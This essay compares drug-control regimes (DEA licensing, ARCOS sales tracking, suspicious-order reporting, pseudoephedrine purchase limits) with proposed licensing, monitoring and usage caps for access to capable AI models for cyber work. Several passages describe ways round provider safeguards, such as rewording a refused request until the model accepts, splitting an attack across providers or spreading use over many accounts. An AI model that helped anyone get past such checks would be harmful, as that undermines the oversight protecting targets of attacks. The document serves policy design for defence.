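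Arms exporters have the weakest protection of the three. The State Department can refuse, suspend or revoke an export licence on grounds of foreign policy or national security, and may withhold reasons that are too sensitive to share. The exporter then has 30 days to ask the department to reconsider.

The AI companies offer speed instead of a formal appeal. Applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, a far shorter wait than anything the DEA offers, but Anthropic does not promise them reasons or a reviewer from outside the company. OpenAI does not let its support staff reverse a failed identity check.

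A provider can cut off access to a hosted model within minutes, so a cyber licensing law could reasonably allow suspension before a hearing. But wrongly cutting off a hospital's security team during a cyberattack can do harm within hours. The law should require the provider to give reasons at once and to have someone who did not make the decision review it within a few days. Like FSAP, the provider could often suspend one employee or one kind of task and let the rest of the team keep working.

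### How the AI companies divide institutions and individuals

An employer sees what its staff do every day and knows which projects are real. It can restrict their accounts, discipline them or call the police. It also has contracts and a reputation to lose, so managers have a reason to watch each tester if the provider threatens to cut off the whole firm. A regulator can fine the firm, whereas a lone user who lives abroad under a false name may be impossible to punish.

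For the middle set of biology questions in BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues recommend that an institution supervise the verified researchers. They also point out that people share credentials, impostors fake them, institutions vary in how well they can monitor staff, and checking someone's identity does not establish what they intend to do. Security firms would have all of these problems.

But licensing only institutions would exclude many of the people who find and fix software flaws. Volunteers, often with no employer or legal entity behind their project, maintain code that large companies depend on. Independent researchers report flaws to software makers for bounties. Without access to capable models, both groups would defend software with weaker tools than some attackers have.

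Anthropic and OpenAI compromise by keeping nearly all individuals at the lowest level. An open-source maintainer can still use Claude to confirm that a reported flaw is real, which is probably enough for most maintenance. But an independent researcher who needs a full exploit to convince a sceptical software maker has to find or form an organisation.

The companies check individuals more directly than an organisation's employees. Someone who applies to Anthropic as an individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. For Anthropic's higher tiers, the organisation attests that it carries out background checks, and its administrator can later add people from the approved team without a new application. OpenAI may verify a large customer as an organisation and skip the identity check on each user. A bug hunter working alone can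 therefore face a closer personal check for the lowest tier than a firm's employee does for a higher one.

FSAP requires checks on individuals even when their institution has a good reputation. Under a similar rule for AI, the provider or a government agency would check everyone who uses the upper tiers. With Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users per organisation, this should be manageable, at least for identity and criminal records.

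An employer's attestation about background checks has the same weakness as the DEA's training checkbox. Software cannot confirm that anyone called a tester's previous employer. Anthropic can more easily enforce its technical rules, because its Console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet them, for example until an administrator has turned off API keys.

### What could replace a state medical licence

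A state medical licence gives the DEA evidence of skill, a board that hears complaints, and a public record that shows whether the doctor is still in good standing. No American state licenses penetration testers in this way. AI companies have to piece together evidence from other places, and each piece does only part of the job:

- **Certificates.** A tester earns the OSCP certificate by breaking into practice systems in an examination. It is good evidence of skill but says little about honesty.
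- **Credit for a reported flaw.** A CVE credit shows that someone found a real flaw and that it became public through a recognised process. The credit stays on the record if the person later turns to crime.
- **A record on a bug bounty platform.** The platform sees how a researcher behaves over time and can ban anyone who breaks its rules. It sees only the work that goes through it.
- **A trusted role in an open-source project.** Other developers can vouch for a maintainer's work, but they may never have met the person.

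A patient attacker can fake the last of these. In 2024 the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on many Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had added it after contributing useful code for about two years and becoming a maintainer. A provider that accepted maintainer status alone would have given that person access.

Singapore's system is closer to medical licensing. Since 2022, companies and freelancers that sell penetration tests there have needed a government licence, and officials consider whether each applicant is a fit and proper person. A similar American licence would give independent testers a credential to show AI companies. It would not help volunteers unless the law let them apply too.

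Credential issuers need to tell AI providers promptly when they withdraw a credential. GAO found that the DEA's register included dead and unlicensed people, partly because the DEA checked state licences once and then waited for someone to report a change. An AI provider could instead check a register of credentials every day and pause an account when the user's credential lapses.

DEA rules also allow a hospital to let doctors in training prescribe under its registration if they don't have their own. The hospital must confirm that state law allows this, give each doctor an individual code, and keep a list of codes that pharmacies and police can check.

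A software foundation or bug bounty platform could sponsor independent researchers in the same way. Each researcher would have a separate login, so the AI company could trace misuse to one person and suspend only that person. FSAP already lets people use a single FBI check at more than one institution, which is why it had 9,225 access approvals for 8,902 people at the end of 2024. AI companies could similarly accept one another's identity checks, so a volunteer would not have to send a passport to each of them.

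Some foundations would refuse, because it would mean taking responsibility for volunteers they do not employ and may never meet. Small projects often have no foundation, so their maintainers would still need to apply as individuals. A provider would have reason to keep them at the level where the model confirms and fixes flaws but does not write finished attacks.

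## Tracking controlled drugs from maker to patient

Vetting can show whether someone seems fit to hold a dangerous drug, but the DEA relies on records to track what they do with it once they have a licence. Until a drug reaches the patient, registrants may pass it only to one another, and each transfer leaves a record. The DEA calls this a "closed system". According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), the aim is for a registrant to be able to account for the drug at all times, from its creation until someone dispenses or destroys it.

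### One batch of oxycodone

A company that plans to make a million 10-milligram tablets of oxycodone, a Schedule II painkiller, needs roughly ten kilograms of the drug, and the DEA limits how much it may buy. Each year the DEA sets a national ceiling, called the aggregate production quota, after considering the Food and Drug Administration's estimate of need. It gives each maker of the raw drug a share of that ceiling and sets a separate quota for the tablet company's purchases.

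When the tablets are ready, a distributor orders some for its warehouse. For Schedule I and II drugs the buyer must use DEA Form 222 or its electronic equivalent. The form carries the buyer's registration number, and the seller records what it shipped and when. Pharmacies use the same form to order from the distributor.

Manufacturers and distributors report these transactions to a DEA database called ARCOS, the Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System. About 1,250 companies enter more than 72 million transactions a year. The DEA can compare what a distributor says it bought with what its suppliers say they sold. But companies are allowed to report only once a quarter, and the DEA often waits a year for complete data, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019).

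The distributor must also look for suspicious orders before it fills them. Under DEA rules, these include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. The distributor must report each one to the DEA. It can then refuse to ship, or investigate and ship only if it finds diversion unlikely. The distributor is well placed to notice a problem, but it has a financial incentive to fill the order anyway.

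The pharmacist dispenses the tablets against a prescription and sends a record to the state's prescription drug monitoring program. ARCOS tracks the tablets only as far as the pharmacy, so only this state database links them to a patient and a doctor. Pharmacists and doctors can use it to spot "doctor shoppers", who collect prescriptions from several doctors at once. Patients can cross state lines, which is why ITIF's *To Do Make Grants to Improve Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2018) urged Congress to give grants only to states that share their data. Each state sets its own terms for federal investigators' access to its database, so the DEA cannot routinely follow a batch to the patient.

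### What the sales records contained

The public learned what was in ARCOS because towns and counties sued the opioid industry. The DEA gave the data to the lawyers, and The Washington Post and a West Virginia newspaper publisher fought the companies and the federal government for a year to see it. In July 2019 a judge released the records for 2006 to 2012. They covered 76 billion pills, or 36 a year for every person in the country, as WUSF's *Opioid Epidemic 'Road Map' Shows 76 Billion Pills Distributed* (2019) reported. That total includes only oxycodone and hydrocodone, which made up about three-quarters of opioid pill shipments to pharmacies, according to The Washington Post (2019).

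The pills went disproportionately to a few places. Fortune (2019) reported that the counties receiving the most opioids were scattered across the eastern United States in 2006 and 2007, but were all in Appalachia by 2012. The Washington Post's *Opioid death rates soared in communities where pain pills flowed* (2019) matched shipments to death records and found a belt of more than 90 counties running from West Virginia through southern Virginia into Kentucky. A Post analysis in the Portland Press Herald found that 15 percent of drugstores bought nearly half the pills.

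One of those drugstores was Shearer Drug in Clinton County, Kentucky, which has about 10,000 residents. It bought nearly 6.8 million pills in the seven years, or 96 a year for each resident. Michael Cummings, a doctor, practised in the same building, which he and the pharmacist co-owned. From 2009 to 2014 Cummings prescribed an average of about 687,000 oxycodone and hydrocodone pills a year. He later pleaded guilty to 13 counts of illegal prescribing.

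A total as high as Shearer Drug's was a good reason for the DEA to visit, although a high total does not prove wrongdoing. A pharmacy in New Mexico that bought 53 pills a year for each county resident supplied four hospices and was for a long time the only drugstore in a county full of retirees. The DEA had the figures, but current and former officials told the Post that it did not regularly search ARCOS for pharmacies with unusual purchases. The federal investigation of Cummings began in 2015, after the county coroner noticed that several people who had died of overdoses were his patients.

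The DEA had also let total production rise. It raised its oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, and made its first large cut in 2017. Many of the companies later argued in court that they had stayed within the permitted totals, according to Axios' *DOJ watchdog slams DEA for approving large surge in opioid production* (2019). This argument is a fair criticism of the DEA but a weak defence for a distributor, because a pharmacy's order can be illegitimate even when national production is within the quota. In 2018 the DEA changed its rules to list diversion among the factors it can consider when setting quotas.

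### Reports that nobody used

In 2008 the DEA built a database for reports of suspicious orders. When the Inspector General's staff examined it a decade later, it held reports from 8 of about 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others sent theirs to DEA field offices, which never uploaded them. When the reviewers asked for those reports, the DEA could not find them, and officials told GAO that some field offices kept reports in accordion folders.

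The electronic systems alone received at least 1.5 million reports between 2014 and GAO's study, but investigators rarely got leads from them. Only two of the eight field offices GAO interviewed had opened a criminal investigation in the previous year mainly because of such a report. Many reports came from software that flagged any order above a fixed number, with no explanation of why the order was suspicious. One office called one company's reports "spot on" because the company visited its customers and described what it found.

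States did no better at enforcing their own rules. The Charleston Gazette-Mail found that in West Virginia, distributors ignored a state rule on suspicious orders for more than a decade and the pharmacy board did not enforce it. Inspectors gave spotless reviews to small-town pharmacies that ordered more pills than local patients could have needed.

### Masters Pharmaceutical

*Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (2017), a decision of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, describes how one drug distributor monitored its orders. In 2008 the DEA accused Masters of filling suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. Masters paid $500,000 to settle and built a monitoring system. Its software compared each pharmacy's orders over 30 days with its highest monthly total from the previous six months, and held any order that took the pharmacy above that total.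 Staff then had to call the pharmacy, check its explanation independently, and get a list of everything it had recently dispensed.

The software held orders as intended, but the staff often mishandled them. They deleted some held orders and reduced others until they no longer triggered the hold, then shipped them without telling the DEA. When one pharmacy explained that it served two small nursing homes, nobody recorded the homes' names or asked how many residents they had. Employees filled other orders with a note saying they did so "with reservation".

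An administrative law judge had found that Masters substantially complied, because she thought the company had to report an order only if diversion was likely. The head of the DEA disagreed and revoked the company's registration, and the court upheld his decision. Under the ruling, an unusual order is suspicious unless the distributor dispels the suspicion. The court accepted that cutting orders may have reduced the supply of oxycodone, but doing so without telling the DEA kept the agency from learning that a pharmacy had asked for too much.

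Hull (2018), who had worked on Masters' case, wrote in *DEA Administrative Decisions* that the court had imposed significant new requirements while the industry still lacked clear rules. The court, however, held that it was applying the existing duty to report, and that a distributor need not investigate an unusual order if it reports the order and declines to fill it.

Nearly nine years passed between the first accusation and the ruling. The DEA can act faster by issuing an immediate suspension, but by then it had mostly stopped doing so. It issued 59 in fiscal year 2011, 14 in 2013 and 5 in 2015. In April 2016 Congress narrowed the power with the Ensuring Patient Access and Effective Drug Enforcement Act. The DEA already had to show an "imminent danger" to public health or safety, but the statute did not define the phrase. The Act defined it as a "substantial likelihood of an immediate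 threat", which the DEA must still show today.

The collapse came before the law that critics blamed for weakening the agency. Officials gave the Inspector General several other reasons for it. Two large operations against Florida clinics and pharmacies had pushed the earlier numbers up. In 2012 a judge criticised the DEA for presenting too little evidence when it suspended the distributor Cardinal Health, and the DEA's lawyers became more cautious. A former acting head of the DEA described relations between its investigators and lawyers as "toxic". The 2016 law may still have made it harder for the DEA to return to its earlier pace.

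The large distributors said in their defense that they were delivery services that kept the authorities informed, according to The Daily Herald's *Data show many companies contributed to U.S. opioid crisis*. In 2021 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to pay states and local governments up to $21 billion over 18 years, without admitting wrongdoing. They also agreed to stop shipping suspicious opioid orders and to keep sales staff out of decisions about which orders are suspicious. The settlement created an independent clearinghouse that combines the three companies' data, so each can learn how much a pharmacy buys from the others.

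### Theft compared with licensed diversion

Cummings had a licence, and so did the pharmacies that bought from Masters. Theft is a separate problem, and registrants must report it along with unexplained losses. *DEA Reporting Requirements, Reporting Tools, & Drug Trends* (Dorsey, 2025) gives combined figures for 2023 and 2024. Employee theft in the table includes suspected cases.

| Registrant | Reports of theft or loss | Main causes |
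|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies | 36,756 | Loss in transit (17,864), packaging discrepancies (9,211), employee theft (6,748) |
| Reverse distributors, which collect unwanted drugs | 18,384 | Packaging discrepancies (9,346), theft by customers or other outsiders (8,139) |
| Hospitals | 6,807 | Employee theft (3,887), loss in transit (2,074) |
| Distributors | 2,098 | Loss in transit (1,561) |
| All others | 1,821 | Employee theft is the largest cause among practitioners |

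Registrants reported 2.8 million units of oxycodone lost or stolen in 2024, 31 percent more than in 2023. Manufacturers and distributors sold 3.1 billion units to pharmacies and other retail registrants in 2024, so the reported losses equal about 0.09 percent of sales. Actual losses are probably higher, because registrants report their own losses and a dishonest one has reason not to.

Even so, licensed people can move far more drugs than thieves can. Cummings' yearly prescriptions, which locks and alarms would not have stopped, equalled more than an eighth of all the oxycodone and hydrocodone that registrants nationwide reported missing in 2024. Some of his patients no doubt needed the drugs, so the comparison shows how much one prescriber can release, not how much he diverted.

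### What people did when the supply tightened

OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, was meant to release its dose slowly, but people who misused it crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 Purdue replaced the tablets with a version that is much harder to crush or dissolve. The change did not affect who could prescribe the drug, but it removed a popular source of misuse nationwide almost at once, so researchers could study what people turned to instead.

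Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the reformulation and rose most where access to both heroin and prescription opioids had been best. For each opioid death that the new tablet prevented, there was one more heroin death. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states and found that heroin deaths rose faster where more people had misused OxyContin before the change.

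These studies are strong evidence that many people switched to heroin. They don't show that reformulation was the only cause, since heroin networks had been spreading across the country for a decade. Fentanyl followed heroin. Shipments of oxycodone and hydrocodone pills fell 45 percent between 2011 and 2019, according to The Washington Post's *The opioid crisis is still very real despite fewer pain pills* (2023), and many of the counties with the highest fentanyl death rates had earlier received large numbers of pills per person. Tightening the licensed supply probably does more good before many people depend on it.

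Attackers who lose access to one AI model will also look for another, but they might have to settle for a weaker one, whereas heroin and fentanyl were at least as potent as the pills they replaced. Restricting the best models could therefore slow attackers even if nearly all of them find a substitute. How much it slows them depends on how good the unrestricted models are.

### AI providers as distributors

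The closest match to a drug distributor is the company that runs a hosted model, or the cloud platform that resells it. Like a distributor, it sees each request and can refuse it. It usually charges by the amount of use, so the heaviest users bring in the most revenue. Under the distributors' settlement, sales staff have no say in whether a customer's orders are suspicious. A cyber licence could apply almost the same rule to a customer's use of a model.

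Masters knew how many tablets a pharmacy ordered, but an AI provider that keeps logs can read both the request and the model's answer. When two companies are involved, though, each may see only part of what a customer does. On Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, Amazon knows who pays, but Anthropic staff cannot yet review the safety flags. A law would have to name the company responsible for reporting, or each could assume that the other was doing it.

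Counting is less useful for AI than for drugs. An investigator can check whether the tablets a pharmacy dispensed and those still on its shelves add up to the number it bought, and a shortfall suggests diversion. A tester who sells a copy of an exploit still has the original, so a count would not reveal the sale.

Masters' six-month limit would also work badly for AI models. A penetration-testing firm may use a model heavily for two weeks, then hardly at all until its next contract. A provider that reported every sudden increase would overwhelm investigators with reports of ordinary business. The better warning signs in the Masters case were about how the pharmacies did business, such as most of their customers paying cash or a car park full of out-of-state number plates. For a model, similar signs might be a target that does not match the stated client, or a user who rewords a refused request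 until the model accepts it.

Suppose someone uses the account of the six-person firm that tests hospitals to write exploits for a payroll company's login system. The provider asks why, and the firm replies that it has a new client. If the provider files that answer without checking it, it repeats Masters' mistake with the nursing homes. The provider should ask for the contract and confirm it with the payroll company, using contact details it finds independently. If it can't confirm the contract, it should stop the work and report it.

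Refusing the request without reporting it, much as Masters used to trim orders without telling anyone, would not be enough. It would protect the payroll company from this model, but the firm, or someone who has stolen its login, could take the same request to another provider.

### A suspicious-use report

The DEA's experience suggests that a useful report on an AI customer would contain:

- the customer's verified identity and access tier, and the model involved;
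- the kind of task and, where the provider can tell, the intended target;
- the reason for suspicion, in enough detail for an investigator to act on;
- what the provider asked the customer and how it checked the answer;
- whether the provider refused the request, allowed it or suspended the account.

The third item needs the most care. Since October 2019 the DEA's online form has required a reason, but a company can choose a code such as "large order size" and leave the explanation blank. An equivalent form for AI that accepted "high-risk cyber request" as a reason would produce equally useless reports.

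Reports should normally leave out the full conversation and any working exploit. Otherwise, a database of suspicious AI use could accumulate attacks on flaws that nobody has fixed yet, which would make it an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Reports about oxycodone don't carry this risk because they can't be used to make the drug. The AI provider could keep the dangerous material and release it to investigators through a legal process.

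The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend their networks, is probably the best first recipient because it could warn the target. The FBI would need the reports that suggest a crime. The National Security Agency would be a poor choice because customers might fear that it would keep their software flaws secret to use in its own operations. The agency in charge should run a single system for all reports and avoid the DEA's split between headquarters and field offices.

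The body receiving AI providers' reports would also need enough staff to read them. In the last quarter of 2024, 127 companies sent the DEA 189,842 reports on controlled drugs, more than four times the number in the first quarter of 2020. If a law penalizes missed reports but not useless ones, providers will report almost everything. GAO recommended that the DEA set measurable targets for what it achieves with its data. The recipient of AI reports could publish how many led to a warning, a suspended account or a prosecution, and tell each provider which of its reports had helped.

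### No register across providers

A distributor normally sees only its own sales, so a pharmacy can stay within its usual limits at each of three distributors while buying far too much in total. In 2018 McKesson's chief executive told Congress that only the DEA could see the whole market. That year the DEA began letting distributors look up how many other suppliers a pharmacy used, and it later added the amounts the pharmacy bought. In 2019 distributors could still check only one pharmacy at a time, with one login per company, although some distributors supplied thousands of pharmacies a day.

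AI companies have no equivalent database. If Anthropic removes a customer for attacking a bank, OpenAI has no shared register to check before approving the same customer. If an attacker splits the work between two companies' models, neither company sees the whole attack.

A shared register would need a common identifier for each customer. ARCOS works because a pharmacy uses the same DEA registration number with every supplier, whereas an AI customer can open accounts under a parent company, a subsidiary and an employee's name. A government licence number would solve this problem for licensed work, but it would not cover people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

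A provider that entered a customer's licence number in the register would need to see only the customer's tier, how many other providers serve it, and whether any of them has suspended it for misuse. DEA officials feared that distributors would use more detailed data to study their competitors, and AI companies would be tempted to do the same, so the register should not name the other providers. It would also have to update within hours, because learning of a suspension a year later would not help anyone stop an attack.

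A shared register would spread mistaken entries as fast as correct ones. If one company wrongly suspends a researcher now, that person can still apply to another, but with a shared register they could lose access to every capable model on the same day. Anyone listed should be able to see and challenge their entry, and the provider that made it should have to justify or remove it within a few days.

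## Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine and what followed

Congress chose to limit purchases of cold tablets containing pseudoephedrine, a methamphetamine ingredient, instead of licensing the people who buy them.

### The 2005 Act and its logbook

Congress had tightened the earlier precursor laws several times. Each time, producers switched to whatever remained uncontrolled, such as tablets in blister packs (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*).

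Oklahoma put the tablets behind the counter in 2004, and more than 30 other states had passed retail controls by November 2005. The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 then set rules for the whole country, which took effect in stages during 2006. According to DEA's *CMEA General Information* and a later study by GAO, the main ones are:

- A shop may sell a customer no more than 3.6 grams a day.
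- A customer may not buy more than 9 grams in 30 days.
- The shop must keep the tablets behind the counter or in a locked cabinet.
- The buyer shows identification and signs a logbook with a name, address, date and time. The shop records the product and quantity.

A pharmacist can't tell from a paper logbook what a customer bought at other stores. Many states therefore adopted the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), a shared database that checks each sale as it happens. If the customer has reached the limit in any participating state, the system displays an instruction to refuse the sale. The clerk can override it if, for example, the customer threatens violence. The manufacturers of pseudoephedrine tablets pay for the system.

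In 2011, shops in 11 states made about 15.5 million sales through NPLEx, and the system blocked about 435,000 more, or 2.7 percent of attempts. The average sale was 2 grams, so the limit did not affect most people buying pseudoephedrine for a cold. Some sales were blocked because the customer was under age or had a methamphetamine conviction, rather than because the purchase exceeded the limit.

### Many buyers, each under the limit

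Methamphetamine producers responded with "smurfing", in which many people each buy a legal amount and pass it to one producer. With a limit of nine grams per buyer every 30 days, a producer who wanted a kilogram of pseudoephedrine in that time would need 112 buyers. Halving the limit would raise the number to 223, but it would also halve what a family with several colds could buy.

According to GAO, people bought boxes for $7 or less and resold them for between $30 and $100. That markup is a rough measure of how much the limit hindered producers. It also paid for recruits, including students, homeless people and the elderly.

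In 2012, Tennessee police found at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. NPLEx blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people buying the maximum in their own names could have bought 648 grams in that time, so the false names may have done more to hide the buyers than to increase the total.

Laboratory counts fell after the first restrictions and then rose again. The figures below include dump sites and equipment seizures as well as working laboratories.

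| | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 24,000 | About 7,000 | Over 15,000 | 13,530 |
| Kentucky | 622 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 914 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2,369 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |

The national figure for 2011 is probably too low, because the DEA ran out of money to clean up laboratories that year and police had less reason to report them. Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee had used electronic tracking the longest, Kentucky since 2008 and the other two since 2006. Officials blamed the rise on smurfing and on a new method for making very small batches. More than 87 percent of the laboratories with a recorded capacity seized between 2008 and 2011 could make less than two ounces at a time, so production rebounded less than the number of laboratories did.

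Blocking sales also had an unexpected drawback. Officers told GAO that investigations took longer once NPLEx stopped illegal purchases. Indiana and Tennessee had earlier used systems that recorded these purchases without stopping them, which gave police a named suspect and grounds for a search warrant.

### Oregon and Mississippi require a prescription

Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi did the same in July 2010. Both states dropped the requirement at the start of 2022.

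Researchers disagree about whether Oregon's prescription rule reduced laboratory incidents, which had already fallen by nearly 63 percent from their 2004 peak before the rule began. GAO used a statistical model that adjusted for factors such as policing and distance from Mexico, and linked the rule to a further fall of more than 90 percent. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of 26 studies by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that an earlier analysis found no effect. That analysis attributed the result to how few laboratories Oregon had left. Incidents in neighbouring Washington fell by 94 percent between 2005 and 2011 without a prescription rule, so Oregon is a weak test of whether such rules work.

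The evidence from Mississippi is better. Economists Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a statistical estimate of what would have happened there without the law. According to the review, laboratory seizures fell by 77 percent in their study and 50 percent in another. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no effect on methamphetamine prices and concluded that production might simply move out of state.

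Buyers crossed state lines. NPLEx recorded more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states by people with Mississippi identification, although some of these purchases were no doubt to treat colds. Arkansas responded by requiring a prescription from almost anyone without an Arkansas identity card. Alabama began requiring a prescription from residents of any state that required one.

Recorded sales and prescriptions of pseudoephedrine in Mississippi fell by about three-quarters, from about 749,000 units in 2009 to 191,000 in 2011. Nobody knows how much of that reduction would have gone to methamphetamine producers. Across the country, manufacturers had already replaced pseudoephedrine in many products with phenylephrine, which stores can keep on open shelves. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration proposed ending the use of phenylephrine in over-the-counter tablets because it does not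 relieve congestion when swallowed, which means some legitimate customers had been buying an ineffective medicine.

### Closing a large supplier

The sharpest drop in supply came in 1995, a decade before the 2005 Act, when the DEA shut down two suppliers whose chemicals were going to methamphetamine producers. It had nothing to do with limits on shoppers. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, traced what happened next through drug prices, hospital records and arrests.

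The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and treatment admissions by 35 percent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price recovered within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Dobkin and Nicosia thought the operation had worked because a few firms dominated the supply of ingredients. The security specialist Adam Shostack quotes the passage in *It's hard to change a market*.

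### State limits and methamphetamine use

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicine on different dates. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg used this staggered timing to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. They published the final version of their study in 2014. Their basic model is:

*Y*<sub>st</sub> = β *OTC*<sub>st</sub> + α<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

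*Y* is an outcome, such as the number of laboratories that police discovered in state *s* in month *t*. *OTC* is 0 before a state's restrictions begin and 1 afterwards, and β is the estimated effect of the law. The α term accounts for lasting differences between states, γ for changes that affected every state in the same month, and ε for the remaining variation.

| Outcome | Estimated change after a state restricted sales |
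|---|---|
| Laboratories discovered | Down 36 percent |
| Production capacity of laboratories in the state | Down 26 percent |
| Price per gram | No significant change from an average of $49 |
| Purity | Up slightly, with weak statistical support |
| Positive drug tests at work and in hospital | No significant change |
| Arrests for possessing or selling drugs of this type | No significant change |

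Dobkin and colleagues could count only the laboratories that police found. Logbooks may have helped police find a larger share of them, which would hide part of the decline. For example, if the number of laboratories fell by 50 percent while each remaining one became 10 percent more likely to be found, the measured fall would be 45 percent.

Drug tests measure use more directly than surveys, where many people hide it, but neither group tested is typical of the population. The laboratory data also end in March 2008, before most of the rebound that GAO recorded. The 36 percent fall is good evidence that the limits disrupted home production at first, but it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasted.

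### Production moves to Mexico

Small American laboratories were never the main source of methamphetamine. The DEA estimated that those making under ten pounds a batch supplied 35 percent of American consumption in 2004. A 26 percent fall in their output would therefore have cut the country's supply by only about 9 percent, an amount larger producers could replace.

Mexican producers did so. A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which Giommoni and colleagues discuss, estimated that the American controls more than doubled domestic production costs. Imports' share of the market rose from about 60 percent to 75 to 85 percent near the border, and from 40 percent to 60 to 75 percent in the areas farthest from it. The increase in imports prevented 62 to 83 percent of the price rise that would otherwise have followed.

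At first the Mexican producers also relied on pseudoephedrine. Mexico began controlling imports in 2005 and banned them in 2008. The 2005 controls cut methamphetamine treatment admissions in Mexico by about 12 percent, according to Medical Xpress' *Drug control efforts in Mexico reduce methamphetamine treatment admissions* (2010). Closing a single pharmaceutical company in 2007 had a much larger effect. The review reports that treatment admissions fell by 56 percent in Mexico and 48 percent in Texas, and the share of Americans who had used methamphetamine in the past month fell by 45 percent.

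Producers then turned to phenyl-2-propanone (P2P), which lets them make methamphetamine without pseudoephedrine. GAO's 2013 report described this methamphetamine as typically half as potent as the kind made from pseudoephedrine. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues examined whether Mexico's rules had caused these weaker types to appear in the United States. Potency later rose. DEA's *2019 National Drug Threat Assessment* reported high potency in the seizures it sampled, average street-level purity above 90 percent through 2017, and low prices through 2018.

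Methamphetamine is still cheap enough to attract new buyers. In July 2026, federal agents in Florida described an unprecedented surge in the drug as cocaine prices rose (Hussey, 2026, *Meth surge hits Palm Beach County as rising cocaine prices push users*). Worldwide seizures roughly tripled between 2014 and 2024, although either greater supply or better policing can increase seizures.

Deaths involving methamphetamine have risen sharply since the purchase limits began. Dobkin and colleagues counted nearly 1,000 American deaths associated with methamphetamine in 2005, and thought the true number was substantially higher. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recorded about 35,000 deaths in 2023 involving psychostimulants, a category that is mostly methamphetamine. Many of those people had also taken fentanyl, so methamphetamine alone did not cause the whole increase. Overdose deaths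 from all drugs have since fallen, from 81,313 in 2024 to a provisional 69,973 in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Overdose Deaths Drop 14% as Cartel Drug Threat Endures* (2026).

### New precursors

P2P is itself controlled, so producers look for unlisted chemicals they can turn into it. Some of these have ordinary industrial uses. Others are "designer precursors", which chemists create to get round the lists and which often have no lawful use.

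On October 2, 2025, the DEA proposed adding one of these chemicals, P2P methyl glycidic acid, to List I, its stricter class of precursors. The control took effect seven months later. On the day of the proposal, the DEA gave a separate entry to 1-boc-4-piperidone, a chemical it already controlled, which producers use to make fentanyl.

According to *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, part of the 2026 world report from the United Nations drug office (UNODC), traffickers relied increasingly on P2P chemicals between 2014 and 2021. After some of those chemicals came under international control, producers in some countries seem to have returned to ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. These two made up about two-thirds of the methamphetamine precursors seized in 2024, though P2P chemicals still dominate seizures in Mexico.

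The trade in fentanyl ingredients has adapted similarly. Total shipments to Mexico have stayed roughly stable since 2020, but the routes, companies and chemicals have changed, according to NSDPI's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026), a University of Virginia study. A regulator who tracked only the companies and chemicals from 2020 could wrongly conclude that controls had reduced the trade.

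### Fewer home laboratories, but no shortage of methamphetamine

Home methamphetamine laboratories harm people who never take the drug. Fires and explosions have caused severe burns, and police found more than 21,000 children affected by the laboratories between 2002 and 2011. Tennessee placed 1,625 children from such homes in foster care over five years, at a cost of about $70 million. An Oregon official told GAO that the state had not removed a child from a home with an active laboratory since 2007.

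These benefits could justify the limits even if people used as much methamphetamine as before. The case is weaker in states where smurfing brought the laboratories back. One study in the review linked the restrictions to rises of about 3 percent in burglary, larceny and aggravated assault, so the net benefit is uncertain.

Giommoni and colleagues judged 14 of 37 interventions effective: both closures of large suppliers, 5 of 10 wholesale controls and 7 of 25 retail controls. They counted a fall in laboratory seizures as a success, so some of the retail successes did not reduce drug use. They could not tell which parts of a law mattered most or how strictly officials had enforced it. But large producers did not depend on local pharmacies, which probably explains much of why retail controls succeeded less often.

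### Usage limits for AI models

An AI company could let every identified user do a small amount of cyber work and require a licence for more. This would suit a volunteer who needs to check a few flaws in an open-source project but has no employer to apply for an access tier on their behalf. As with pseudoephedrine, the limit would work best if ordinary users rarely reached it.

The company should count the computing time spent searching for flaws rather than the number of finished exploits, because attackers can copy a finished exploit. A large search may need many attempts.

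If each account were limited to 20 hours of automated searching a month, an attacker who wanted 1,000 hours in a month would need 50 accounts, just as a smurfing operation needs many shoppers. Recruiting account holders might be easier than recruiting shoppers, who have to return to a pharmacy for every purchase. The strength of the identity checks would therefore matter more than the exact number of hours.

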